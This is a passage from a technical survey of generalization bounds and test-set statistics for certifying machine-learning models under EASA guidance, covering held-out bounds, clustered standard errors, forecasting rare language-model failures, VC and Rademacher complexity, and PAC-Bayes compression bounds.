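Kawaguchi and colleagues, whose work EASA cites for the test-phase route, prove a variant in *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017). They argue that deep learning generalizes partly because developers select models on held-out data. Their variant uses an upper limit $\gamma^2$ on the variance of the loss, so it is tighter when losses vary little. They illustrate it with 10,000 examples, 90% confidence and a trillion candidate models. The formula gives a margin of 7.9 percentage points in the worst case and about 0.6 if $\gamma$ is 0.05. The paper prints 6.94 and 0.49, which are the values for a billion candidates. The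 bound is usable with either number of candidates.

The list of candidates may depend on the training data in any way, but not on the held-out data. If held-out scores guide the search, $k$ must count every model the search could have reached, not just those it scored. Suppose a team works in 20 rounds, tries ten variants in each, and continues from the one with the best score on the 10,000 images. It scores 200 models, and using $k = 200$ would give a margin of 2.2 points. But with different scores the team would have continued from different variants. The search could have reached about $10^{20}$ models in all, so the correct margin is 5.0 points.

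Even that is only possible because the team followed a rule. Engineers who look at the failures, discuss them, and collect more images of wet runways have no list of what they might have done instead, so they have no $k$ to put into the formula and need a new test set. Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set if they control this carefully. One way to do so would be to declare $k$ in advance and increase the margin to account for it.

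### Correlated examples and wrong labels

The proof also assumed independence when it split the expectation into a product. An earlier example had 50,000 frames from 40 landing approaches. If the frames were independent, the margin at 99% confidence would be 0.7 percentage points. If only the approaches are independent, the safe procedure is to average the loss within each approach and treat the 40 averages as the sample. If each approach has the same number of frames, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 24 points. The correct margin probably lies between these two, but the applicant can claim a margin below 24 points only with evidence about how strongly the frames are correlated.

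Language-model tests have the same problem, because many of them ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a sample from a much larger imaginary population of questions, and adapts a method from the social sciences to groups of related questions. The usual standard error measures how much an average score would vary from sample to sample if all questions were independent. The clustered standard error adds the correlations within each group:

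$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{c} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. If scores within a group are unrelated, the added term is close to zero. If they always agree, each group counts as a single observation. Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three tests. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio shows how many independent questions would have been equally informative:

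| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

The largest of the three tests is thus less informative than one about a third its size. Both reading tests ask several questions per passage but need different corrections, so one cannot predict the correction from the format. Clustered standard errors rely on a large-sample approximation, so they work for hundreds of groups but would be unreliable for 40 landings.

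Counting repeated answers to the same question as separate trials also gives false precision. A language model that picks its words at random can answer differently each time. Averaging several answers reduces that noise, but not the noise from which questions happen to be in the test. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited repetition reduces the variance by only two thirds. These methods are standard in other sciences, but evaluators have been slow to adopt them. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for the purpose, attributes this to the lack of a tested, ready-made implementation.

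The test measures how often the model disagrees with the labels, some of which may be wrong. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the true error rate can be as high as the measured rate plus η, because the model may have repeated the annotators' mistakes. This is quite likely if the same people labeled the training images. If the required error rate is 0.1% and 0.5% of the labels are wrong, no number of test images is enough to show that the model meets the requirement. EASA asks applicants to pay special attention to verifying manual labels. By the zero-failure rule, limiting η to 0.1% at 95% confidence requires experts to recheck about 3,000 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes.

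### Forecasting failures beyond the test

A bound from 1,000 clean trials cannot exclude failure rates much below one in 1,000, and a popular language model answers billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate rarer failures by recording more than a pass or fail for each test query. Since the model's answers vary, every query has some probability of producing a given bad behavior, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refused in the test may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10, and the higher it is, the closer the model is to failing.

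They then study how the worst query's elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. In extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century, the upper tails of many distributions take one of three forms. In one of these, the Gumbel form, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line as the score increases. The team fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

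Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line puts the one-in-100 query at a score of −1.5 and the one-in-1,000 query at −1.2, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 1.1% and 3.6%. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.3, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a score of about −0.6, or a probability of 16%. Even if the model refused all 1,000 test queries, a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that elicits the unwanted output about one time in six.

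For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, not of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled complete answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

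These are good forecasts of a difficult quantity, but they are not bounds. They have no δ, and they underestimate the risk about a third of the time, which would be unacceptable in an approval. The method still assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which attackers who adapt to the model will violate. It also assumes that the trend is already linear at the ten worst test queries and stays linear beyond them. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, and they think that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation. Butler and Finelli would have objected, since they saw little reason to believe that a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates remains so at extremely low ones, where nobody can check it. The method seems most useful as an early warning, because a forecast of high risk is a much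 stronger reason to delay a release than a forecast of low risk is to approve one.

### Why anyone would want a training-set bound

A held-out bound does not depend on the size of the model and needs only 23,000 examples for a margin of one percentage point, which raises the question of why researchers work on bounds computed from training data. Training-set bounds do not solve the $10^{-9}$ problem either, because a sample of $n$ examples, whether used for training or testing, will usually contain no instance of a failure that occurs much less than once in $n$ cases. They are also generally looser at equal sample size, because they must account for the model having been selected using those same examples.

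A bound computed from the training data has the advantage of using data the developer already has. This matters most where labeled examples are scarce, as they were for MLEAP's photographs of aircraft damage. A language model's training text is also vastly larger than any test set. If the model was trained on much of the public internet, developers may struggle to find text they can be sure it has not seen.

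A held-out bound also covers only a single set of weights. After retraining, the developer has to test again, ideally on fresh data, while a theorem about the training procedure applies to every run. *Generalization in Deep Learning* distinguishes several practical roles for generalization theory: guaranteeing the expected risk, guaranteeing that the gap is small or shrinks with more data, and guiding the search for better models. A test set serves the first purpose very well. It can also be used to measure the gap of a finished model, but not to explain why a network with far more weights than training examples has a small gap, or to predict whether the next network will.

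## Bounds from model complexity and why they fail for large networks

The correction for choosing among $k$ models suggests a way to bound the error without a test set, because training also chooses one model from all those the network's weights could encode. If a runway detector has a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, there are $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible detectors. This set is fixed before anyone collects an image, so the formula for the best of $k$ models also applies to the training images. Here $\ln k$ is about 22 million, and with 50,000 training images the margin is roughly 1,500 percentage points.

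This bound is valid but vacuous. It is the simplest case of uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers every model in a class at once:

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\Big[\,\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big|R(h) - \hat{R}_S(h)\big| \le \varepsilon\,\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The class $\mathcal{H}$ usually contains every model with a given architecture, and the supremum (sup) is the largest gap among them. So the guarantee holds for whichever model the training algorithm returns, but ε has to be large enough to cover the model with the largest gap, even if training would never produce that model.

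### Shattering and the VC dimension

Counting weight settings is crude because many settings classify the images identically. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways a model can label the examples. For example, a detector might report a runway whenever an image is brighter than some threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on $n$ images of different brightness they produce only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible labelings.

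A class shatters a set of examples if its models can produce every possible labeling of that set. The VC dimension, $d$, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The brightness threshold can give a single image either label, but it can never label the darker of two images "runway" and the brighter one "no runway", so its VC dimension is 1. A straight line in a plane can label three points in all eight possible ways, provided they are not in a row, but it cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so its VC dimension is 3.

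On $n \ge d$ examples, a class produces at most $(en/d)^d$ labelings, and the logarithm of this number replaces $\ln k$ in the bound. EASA prints one of the resulting formulas in its explanation of LM-04:

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

For the brightness threshold with 50,000 images and 99% confidence, this gives 1.8 percentage points, which is a useful bound on a useless detector.

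For a network, suppose first that $d$ equals the number of weights, and ask how many examples bring the gap down to 0.01. Squaring both sides gives

$$10^{-4}\,n = d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)$$

At 99% confidence the last term is 4.6, which is negligible next to a million. Dividing by $d$ and writing $r$ for the number of examples per weight leaves

$$r = 10^4 \ln(2r)$$

Starting with $r = 100{,}000$, the right-hand side is about 122,000. Substituting that for $r$ gives 124,000, and further rounds hardly change it. The detector therefore needs about 124,000 independent examples per weight, or $1.2 \times 10^{11}$ for a million weights and $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ for a billion. A camera taking ten images a second would need about 390 years to collect enough for a million weights, even if every frame were independent. A held-out test needs only 23,000 examples in total for the same margin.

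Even without the logarithm, the bound requires too many examples. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) quotes a textbook result in which $n$ only has to exceed a constant times $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. Even if that constant were 1, a million weights would require $10^{10}$ examples at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The number of weights also understates the VC dimension of a deep network. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They showed that with $W$ weights and $L$ layers, the largest possible VC dimension grows roughly as $W L \log W$. Depth increases the VC dimension because a single weight can store many labels in its binary digits, and successive layers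 can extract them.

This proof allows weights with unlimited digits. With 32-bit weights there are at most $2^{32W}$ models, so they cannot shatter more than $32W$ examples. Counting those models directly, as in the opening example, gives about 111,000 examples per weight for a gap of 0.01. This is almost the same as the result from EASA's formula and does not require knowing the VC dimension.

Applicants could easily misuse EASA's formula. If the detector has a million weights and 500,000 training images, then $2n/d = 1$, the logarithm is zero, and the formula gives a gap below 0.3 percentage points. With fewer images, the logarithm is negative. The formula makes sense only when $n$ is well above $d$. EASA does not state this condition beside the formula, and large networks usually violate it.

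### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension depends on the hardest set of examples anyone could find, even if the actual data are much easier. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well the class can fit coin flips on the applicant's own sample. Let each model $h$ output +1 or −1, and let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ be the results of $n$ fair coin flips, also +1 or −1. Then

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big]$$

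A class with one model has a complexity of 0, because coin flips agree with it half the time on average. A class that shatters the sample has a complexity of 1. For two images, a brightness threshold can match three of the four possible coin-flip labelings perfectly, for a value of 1 each. The best value for the fourth is 0, so the complexity is the average, 0.75. It falls to about 0.15 for 100 images and 0.007 for 50,000, because the share of coin flips that the best threshold matches gets closer to half as the number of images grows.

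A standard theorem turns this into a bound for the 0-or-1 loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}_S(h) + \hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S(\mathcal{H}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the brightness threshold with 50,000 images, the two added terms come to 2.9 percentage points at 99% confidence. If the complexity is close to 1, the bound is vacuous even with a training error of zero.

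### Networks that fit random labels

In 2016, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran what amounts to a direct test of this complexity on real networks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training. They trained several standard networks on the correct labels, then trained them again on the same images with random labels, leaving the training settings unchanged. These are the results with data augmentation and weight decay switched off:

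| Network | Weights | Correct labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

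For Inception, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with correct labels and 90 with random ones. The architecture, number of weights, training algorithm and number of images were the same. A bound that depends only on these must be at least 90 points, so it cannot explain the gap of 14. Zhang and colleagues infer that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is close to 1. They extend the argument to bounds based on uniform stability, because it also does not depend on the labels.

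The effect also appeared with larger images. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels and scored 0.11% on the test images, about the same as guessing. Fitting random labels does not require a special network design. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct examples, where $d$ now stands for the number of input values. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, that is 102,352 weights, far fewer than any of the four networks had.

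Regularization, the use of techniques that discourage complicated solutions, does not seem to confine training to a much smaller class. Switching off the regularizers reduced the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, the larger network still fitted 91.18% of random labels with dropout and weight decay switched on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly argues that if training effectively chose from a simple class, random labels should produce a high training error, which they do not.

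### Norms and margins

The random-label result does not rule out bounds whose penalty varies with the trained model. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) calls these bounds non-uniform, in contrast to VC and Rademacher bounds, which apply the same penalty to every model in the class. A network that fits random labels might have larger weights than one that fits correct labels, and a non-uniform bound could give it a larger penalty.

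The best-known attempt is by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. It combines two measurements. The margin on an example is the network's score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other category. The spectral norm of a layer, $s_i$, is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input. Multiplying these norms limits how much a small change to an image can change the scores of a ReLU network. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

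$$R \le \hat{R}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\|X\|\,C}{\gamma n}\ln w + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right), \qquad C = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L} s_i\Big)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

Here $\hat{R}_\gamma$ is at most the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, $w$ is the width of the widest layer, $b_i$ measures how far layer $i$ is from a reference matrix chosen in advance, and $\|X\|$ is the overall size of the inputs, which grows as $\sqrt{n}$. The bound has to divide by γ because doubling the last layer's weights doubles its spectral norm without changing any classification. It also doubles every margin, so the ratio of norm to margin stays the same.

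The bound depends on the number of weights only through the logarithm of the width. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with correct and random labels and found that the product of spectral norms closely followed the generalization gap. Dividing the margins by the complexity term in the bound also revealed that random labels were the harder task, which the raw margins had not shown. The measure therefore distinguishes correct labels from random ones, which the VC dimension cannot do.

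However, this bound does not give an applicant a number, because $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The product of norms can also be enormous. Ten layers that each stretch some input threefold contribute a factor of about 59,000. Bartlett and colleagues used the bound mainly to compare tasks.

Such bounds can also get worse with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every image. As the number of training examples $n$ grew, the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the spectral bound and a closely related bound grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the weight norms in their numerators kept growing. At these rates, sixteen times as many images would cut the error by a factor of about 3.3 and raise the bounds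 by a factor of at least 6.6. The bounds behaved better when each update used more images. Still, a team that used one to plan its data collection under LM-04 could conclude that it should collect fewer images.

### Testing complexity measures on thousands of networks

Even a vacuous bound would help developers if it ranked networks correctly by generalization gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested whether 40 complexity measures could do this. They trained more than 10,000 image-recognition networks to the same training loss, using CIFAR-10 and a collection of photographed house numbers, and varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size. They then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by actual gap.

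A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means a reversed order. An overall correlation can mislead because a measure might reflect only a network's depth. Jiang and colleagues found that a measure that reflected depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in one setting at a time and averaged the correlations over the seven settings, which reduced this measure's score to 0.11.

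Many measures based on weight norms predicted generalization poorly, and one based on the product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with it. MLEAP later found the same kind of reversal. Measures of sharpness, which capture how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best. They are related to the PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over nearby models.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to averaging because a theory that predicts the effect of width correctly and the effect of depth backwards can still have a respectable average. They looked instead at the worst cases for 24 measures, derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, in about 1.6 million ranking evaluations. For every measure, they found at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.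 Most measures did correctly predict the effect of more training data. This is compatible with Nagarajan and Kolter's result, which was worst when each update used a single image.

An applicant has one network and one set of training conditions, so a measure's worst case matters more than its average. A measure that ranks most networks correctly may still be wrong about that one, and even a correct ranking would not establish an error rate.

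### A limit on uniform convergence

The bounds discussed so far might be loose only because the model classes they cover are too large. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by shrinking the class as far as possible. They kept only the models that a given algorithm returns on data from a given distribution, excluding the least favorable fraction δ of data sets. Even for this class, they constructed cases where uniform convergence gives an almost vacuous bound although every model in the class makes almost no errors on new data.

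The paper's simplest example is a linear classifier, which adds up the weighted coordinates of an input and uses the sign of the total as its answer. Each input has a few informative coordinates and very many that contain only random noise. After training, the informative part contributes 4 points toward the correct answer. The weights on the noisy part are a sum of the noise in the training examples, so on any one of those examples the noisy part contributes about 32 more points. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights and contributes almost nothing, so the informative part decides the answer and the test error is tiny.

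Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example makes the noise contribute about −32 points, which brings the total to −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Reversed noise is just as probable as the original, so the altered data set is as typical a sample as the training set. Uniform convergence requires a small gap for every model in the class on every data set outside the excluded fraction δ. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no choice of excluded data sets removes all the bad pairings of models and data sets. If the test error is at most $\epsilon$, the bound on the gap is at least $1 - \epsilon$.

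They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network's test error fell as the training set grew. Yet when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. Its decision boundary was accurate in general but had small distortions around the training points.

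The theorem concerns two-sided uniform convergence, which limits the gap in both directions, although an applicant needs only an upper limit on the true risk. Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided, and they show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in their examples. They do not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization, for a modified network, or from methods such as stability. The result is consistent with the classical theory. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning under every distribution and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

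Negrea and colleagues replied in defense of uniform convergence. They introduce a surrogate $Q$, a model or a random choice of models that behaves much like the trained model $h$ but comes from a better-behaved class. In expectation, the gap then splits into three parts:

$$R(h) - \hat{R}_S(h) = \big[R(h) - R(Q)\big] + \big[R(Q) - \hat{R}_S(Q)\big] + \big[\hat{R}_S(Q) - \hat{R}_S(h)\big]$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part, and other arguments cover the rest. In an example modeled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the training data was enough for this approach to work. The reply succeeds as an explanation, but it is hard to turn into a certificate. In the reply's linear regression example, the surrogate is the model that training would have produced from noiseless labels, which a developer does not have.

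### A limit on bounds that ignore the algorithm or the data

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader argument that does not depend on uniform convergence. It calls a bound uniformly tight if the bound is close to the true risk for every combination of training algorithm and data distribution. If the model class has VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, no bound calculated only from the training set, the trained model and the model class can be uniformly tight. Any estimate of the true risk from these inputs will then be wrong by about 1/8 or more in a large share of cases.

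A simplified example shows where the 1/8 comes from. Suppose the class shatters a pool of 1,000 equally likely images, and the trained model $h$ fits the 500 of them in the training set. In the first case, the algorithm always returns $h$, whatever the data, and $h$ happens to be correct on every image, so the true risk is zero. In the second, the algorithm picked $h$ from the many models that fit, and the predictions of $h$ on the other 500 images are unrelated to their labels. Then $h$ is wrong on about half of those, and the true risk is 25%. The training set, model and class are the same in both cases, so the bound is too, and it must be at least 25% to be valid. Even an estimate halfway between the two risks is off by 12.5 percentage points, or 1/8. In the second case, the gap between training error and true risk is 25 percentage points, but EASA's formula would put it below 9.6 at 99%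 confidence.

Taking the algorithm into account only partly helps. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain sets of rules well, no bound can be tight for it under every distribution, even a bound that uses a full description of the algorithm. In one example, each input is a list of numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is the remainder when a weighted sum of them is divided by 11. Any two rules with different weights disagree on 10/11 of the inputs. With fewer examples than unknown weights, several rules fit the data. An algorithm that favors some of them makes no errors if the true rule is a favorite and is wrong about 91% of the time otherwise. Estimating the true risk of such algorithms can be hardly better than tossing a coin, because any estimate can miss by 0.45 with a probability above 0.4.

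These theorems allow a bound to be tight for one algorithm on one kind of data. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that researchers state which distributions a bound is meant for, or what they assume about the algorithm. They concede that their definition of an overparameterized setting may not fit the cases that matter in practice, and that opinions differ on which published bounds the theorems cover. They also concede that uniform tightness may not be an important goal, since researchers can often check empirically whether a particular bound is tight.

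The last objection is strong from EASA's point of view, because an applicant needs a tight bound only for its own detector. But the theorems show that, in these settings, the applicant cannot use the training data alone to tell a good model from a bad one that fits equally well. To get a tight bound, it has to add an assumption about how runway images relate to their labels, or about what its training algorithm does with those images, and then persuade EASA that the assumption is true. A held-out test avoids this, because the model's results on new images show which kind of model it is.

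### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not reversed this assessment. In October 2025, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reported that VC and Rademacher bounds are often vacuous for large language models because the models have so many parameters and the usual training loss has no upper limit. A position paper from the same month, *Position* (2025), is subtitled "Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile".

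Theorists are still trying to improve the norm bounds, but on much smaller problems. The title of an April 2026 paper, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, refers only to shallow networks and describes non-vacuous bounds as a goal. For networks with billions of weights, the more productive approach has been to base the bound on the length of a description of the trained model instead of the size of the model class.

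## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The correction for choosing among $k$ models divides the tolerated failure probability δ equally among them. With $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible runway detectors, each detector's share is tiny, so the margin is enormous. Developers can instead divide δ unequally, if they do so before seeing the data. If they give larger shares to the models that training is likely to produce, the margin for those models can be much smaller.

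### Description length

Give each model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights summing to at most 1, and allow Hoeffding's inequality to fail for $h$ with probability at most $\delta P(h)$. The probability that it fails for any model is still at most δ. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Equal weights of $1/k$ give the old formula. A convenient way to set unequal weights is to choose a code that describes each model as a string of bits, where no complete description is the beginning of another. A model with a description of $K$ bits then gets the weight $2^{-K}$, and a standard result guarantees that these weights sum to at most 1. The margin becomes

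$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is the description-length bound, the basic compression bound. The number of weights in the network affects the bound only through $K$. A billion-weight network with a 100-bit description has the same margin as any other model with a description that long.

Few networks compress that well. With 50,000 images and 99% confidence, the detector must compress to about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, for a margin of ten percentage points, and to 7 bits for a margin of one point. The formula is pessimistic for accurate models, for the same reason that Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare errors. If the detector makes no errors on the training images, an exact count gives $R \le (K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. A bound of 1% then allows about 89 bytes, while the uncompressed detector takes up four million.

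### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Specifying one exact setting of the weights takes more bits than necessary if many similar settings work equally well. Suppose a million models have the same $P(h)$. Singling out one adds $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$ to the numerator. If 1,000 of them fit the data equally well, a developer could have the system pick one of these at random for each answer. Singling out this group adds only $\ln(1{,}000{,}000/1{,}000) \approx 6.9$.

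PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to arbitrary distributions. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The prior $P$ is a distribution over models that the developer fixes before seeing the data. The posterior $Q$ is the distribution the developer ends up with after training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

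It is zero if the two are equal, and large if $Q$ concentrates on models that were improbable under $P$. David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, give one of the sharpest versions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat{R}_S(Q),\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}$$

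Here $R(Q)$ and $\hat{R}_S(Q)$ are the true and empirical risks averaged over models drawn from $Q$, and $\mathrm{kl}(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ measures how far apart two error rates are. Since $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$ is at least $2(q-p)^2$, a looser but more readable version follows:

$$R(Q) \le \hat{R}_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If $Q$ always picks the same model, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, and this is the description-length bound with a small extra term.

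The proof shows why the prior must not depend on the data. For any fixed model, the quantity $e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat{R},R)}$ averages at most $2\sqrt{n}$ over random samples. If $P$ is also fixed, the same limit holds after averaging over models drawn from $P$. Markov's inequality then bounds this average over $P$ on the actual sample by $2\sqrt{n}/\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The last step replaces the average over $P$ with one over $Q$, which adds a $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ term. If the applicant chose $P$ after looking at the sample, $P$ would depend on the sample and the second step would fail. The applicant could then put the whole prior on the trained network, report a divergence of zero, and appear to certify even a program that only stored the training images.

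The posterior has no such restriction. Because the theorem covers every $Q$ at once, the developer can search for the $Q$ with the lowest bound. Despite the Bayesian vocabulary, the prior does not have to reflect anyone's beliefs. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose, but not false. EASA would therefore only have to check that the applicant fixed the prior in advance, not judge whether it is plausible.

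### The first non-vacuous numbers

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) revived a method that Langford and Caruana had applied in 2001 to networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The task was only to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

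They first trained each network normally. They then replaced each weight with a bell curve centered on its trained value, and adjusted the centers and widths to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. Wider curves reduce the divergence from the prior but add noise to the network's outputs. For the prior, they used bell curves centered on the random initial weights, which are independent of the data and closer to the trained weights than zero is.

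At 96.5% confidence, the bound on the error rate rose only from 16.1% to 22.3% as the number of weights increased from 471,000 to 2.4 million. The error on held-out data was about 3%, and guessing would give 50%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the 600-unit network on random labels, the divergence rose from about 5,100 to about 201,000 and the bound became vacuous. Unlike VC and Rademacher bounds, this bound therefore distinguishes training on correct labels from training on random ones.

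When EASA mentions that compression can help, it cites a different paper, *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018). Arora and colleagues added noise to the input of one layer of a trained network and found that the noise faded as it passed through later layers. A layer can therefore tolerate a rough approximation of its weights. They compress each layer by recording only how strongly its weight matrix correlates with a set of random matrices fixed in advance.

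For a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they estimated how many parameters each layer effectively has. One late layer with 2.36 million weights had only about 22,700 effective parameters. Some early layers had more effective parameters than weights, including one with 590,000 weights and 3.5 million effective parameters. Even though these estimates omit constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth, their total far exceeds the 50,000 training images. The total is far smaller than the norm bounds, the closest of which was around $10^{15}$ on the same scale, but an applicant who followed EASA's reference would not find a usable number there.

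In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used existing compression methods to compute generalization bounds. They removed 98.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, a small network for MNIST, and stored each remaining weight as a 4-bit reference to a short list of values. This shrank the network from 168 to 8.1 KiB. Because the network tolerated some random noise in its weights, the PAC-Bayes theorem allowed them to subtract another 1.9 KiB. The remaining 6.2 KiB, or 0.85 bits per training image, gave an error bound of 46% on the ten-digit task.

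For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones, from 5.9 MiB to an effective size of 350 KiB. The resulting bound on the error rate was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among 1,000 categories. This result depends on the sharp version of the theorem. The compressed network misclassified 35% of the training images, and because its size was more than two bits per training image, the square-root version would add 88 percentage points, for a total of about 123%. They acknowledge that their bounds are "far from tight", and estimate that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would get a tight bound if it could be compressed to 30 KiB.

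### Priors that use part of the data

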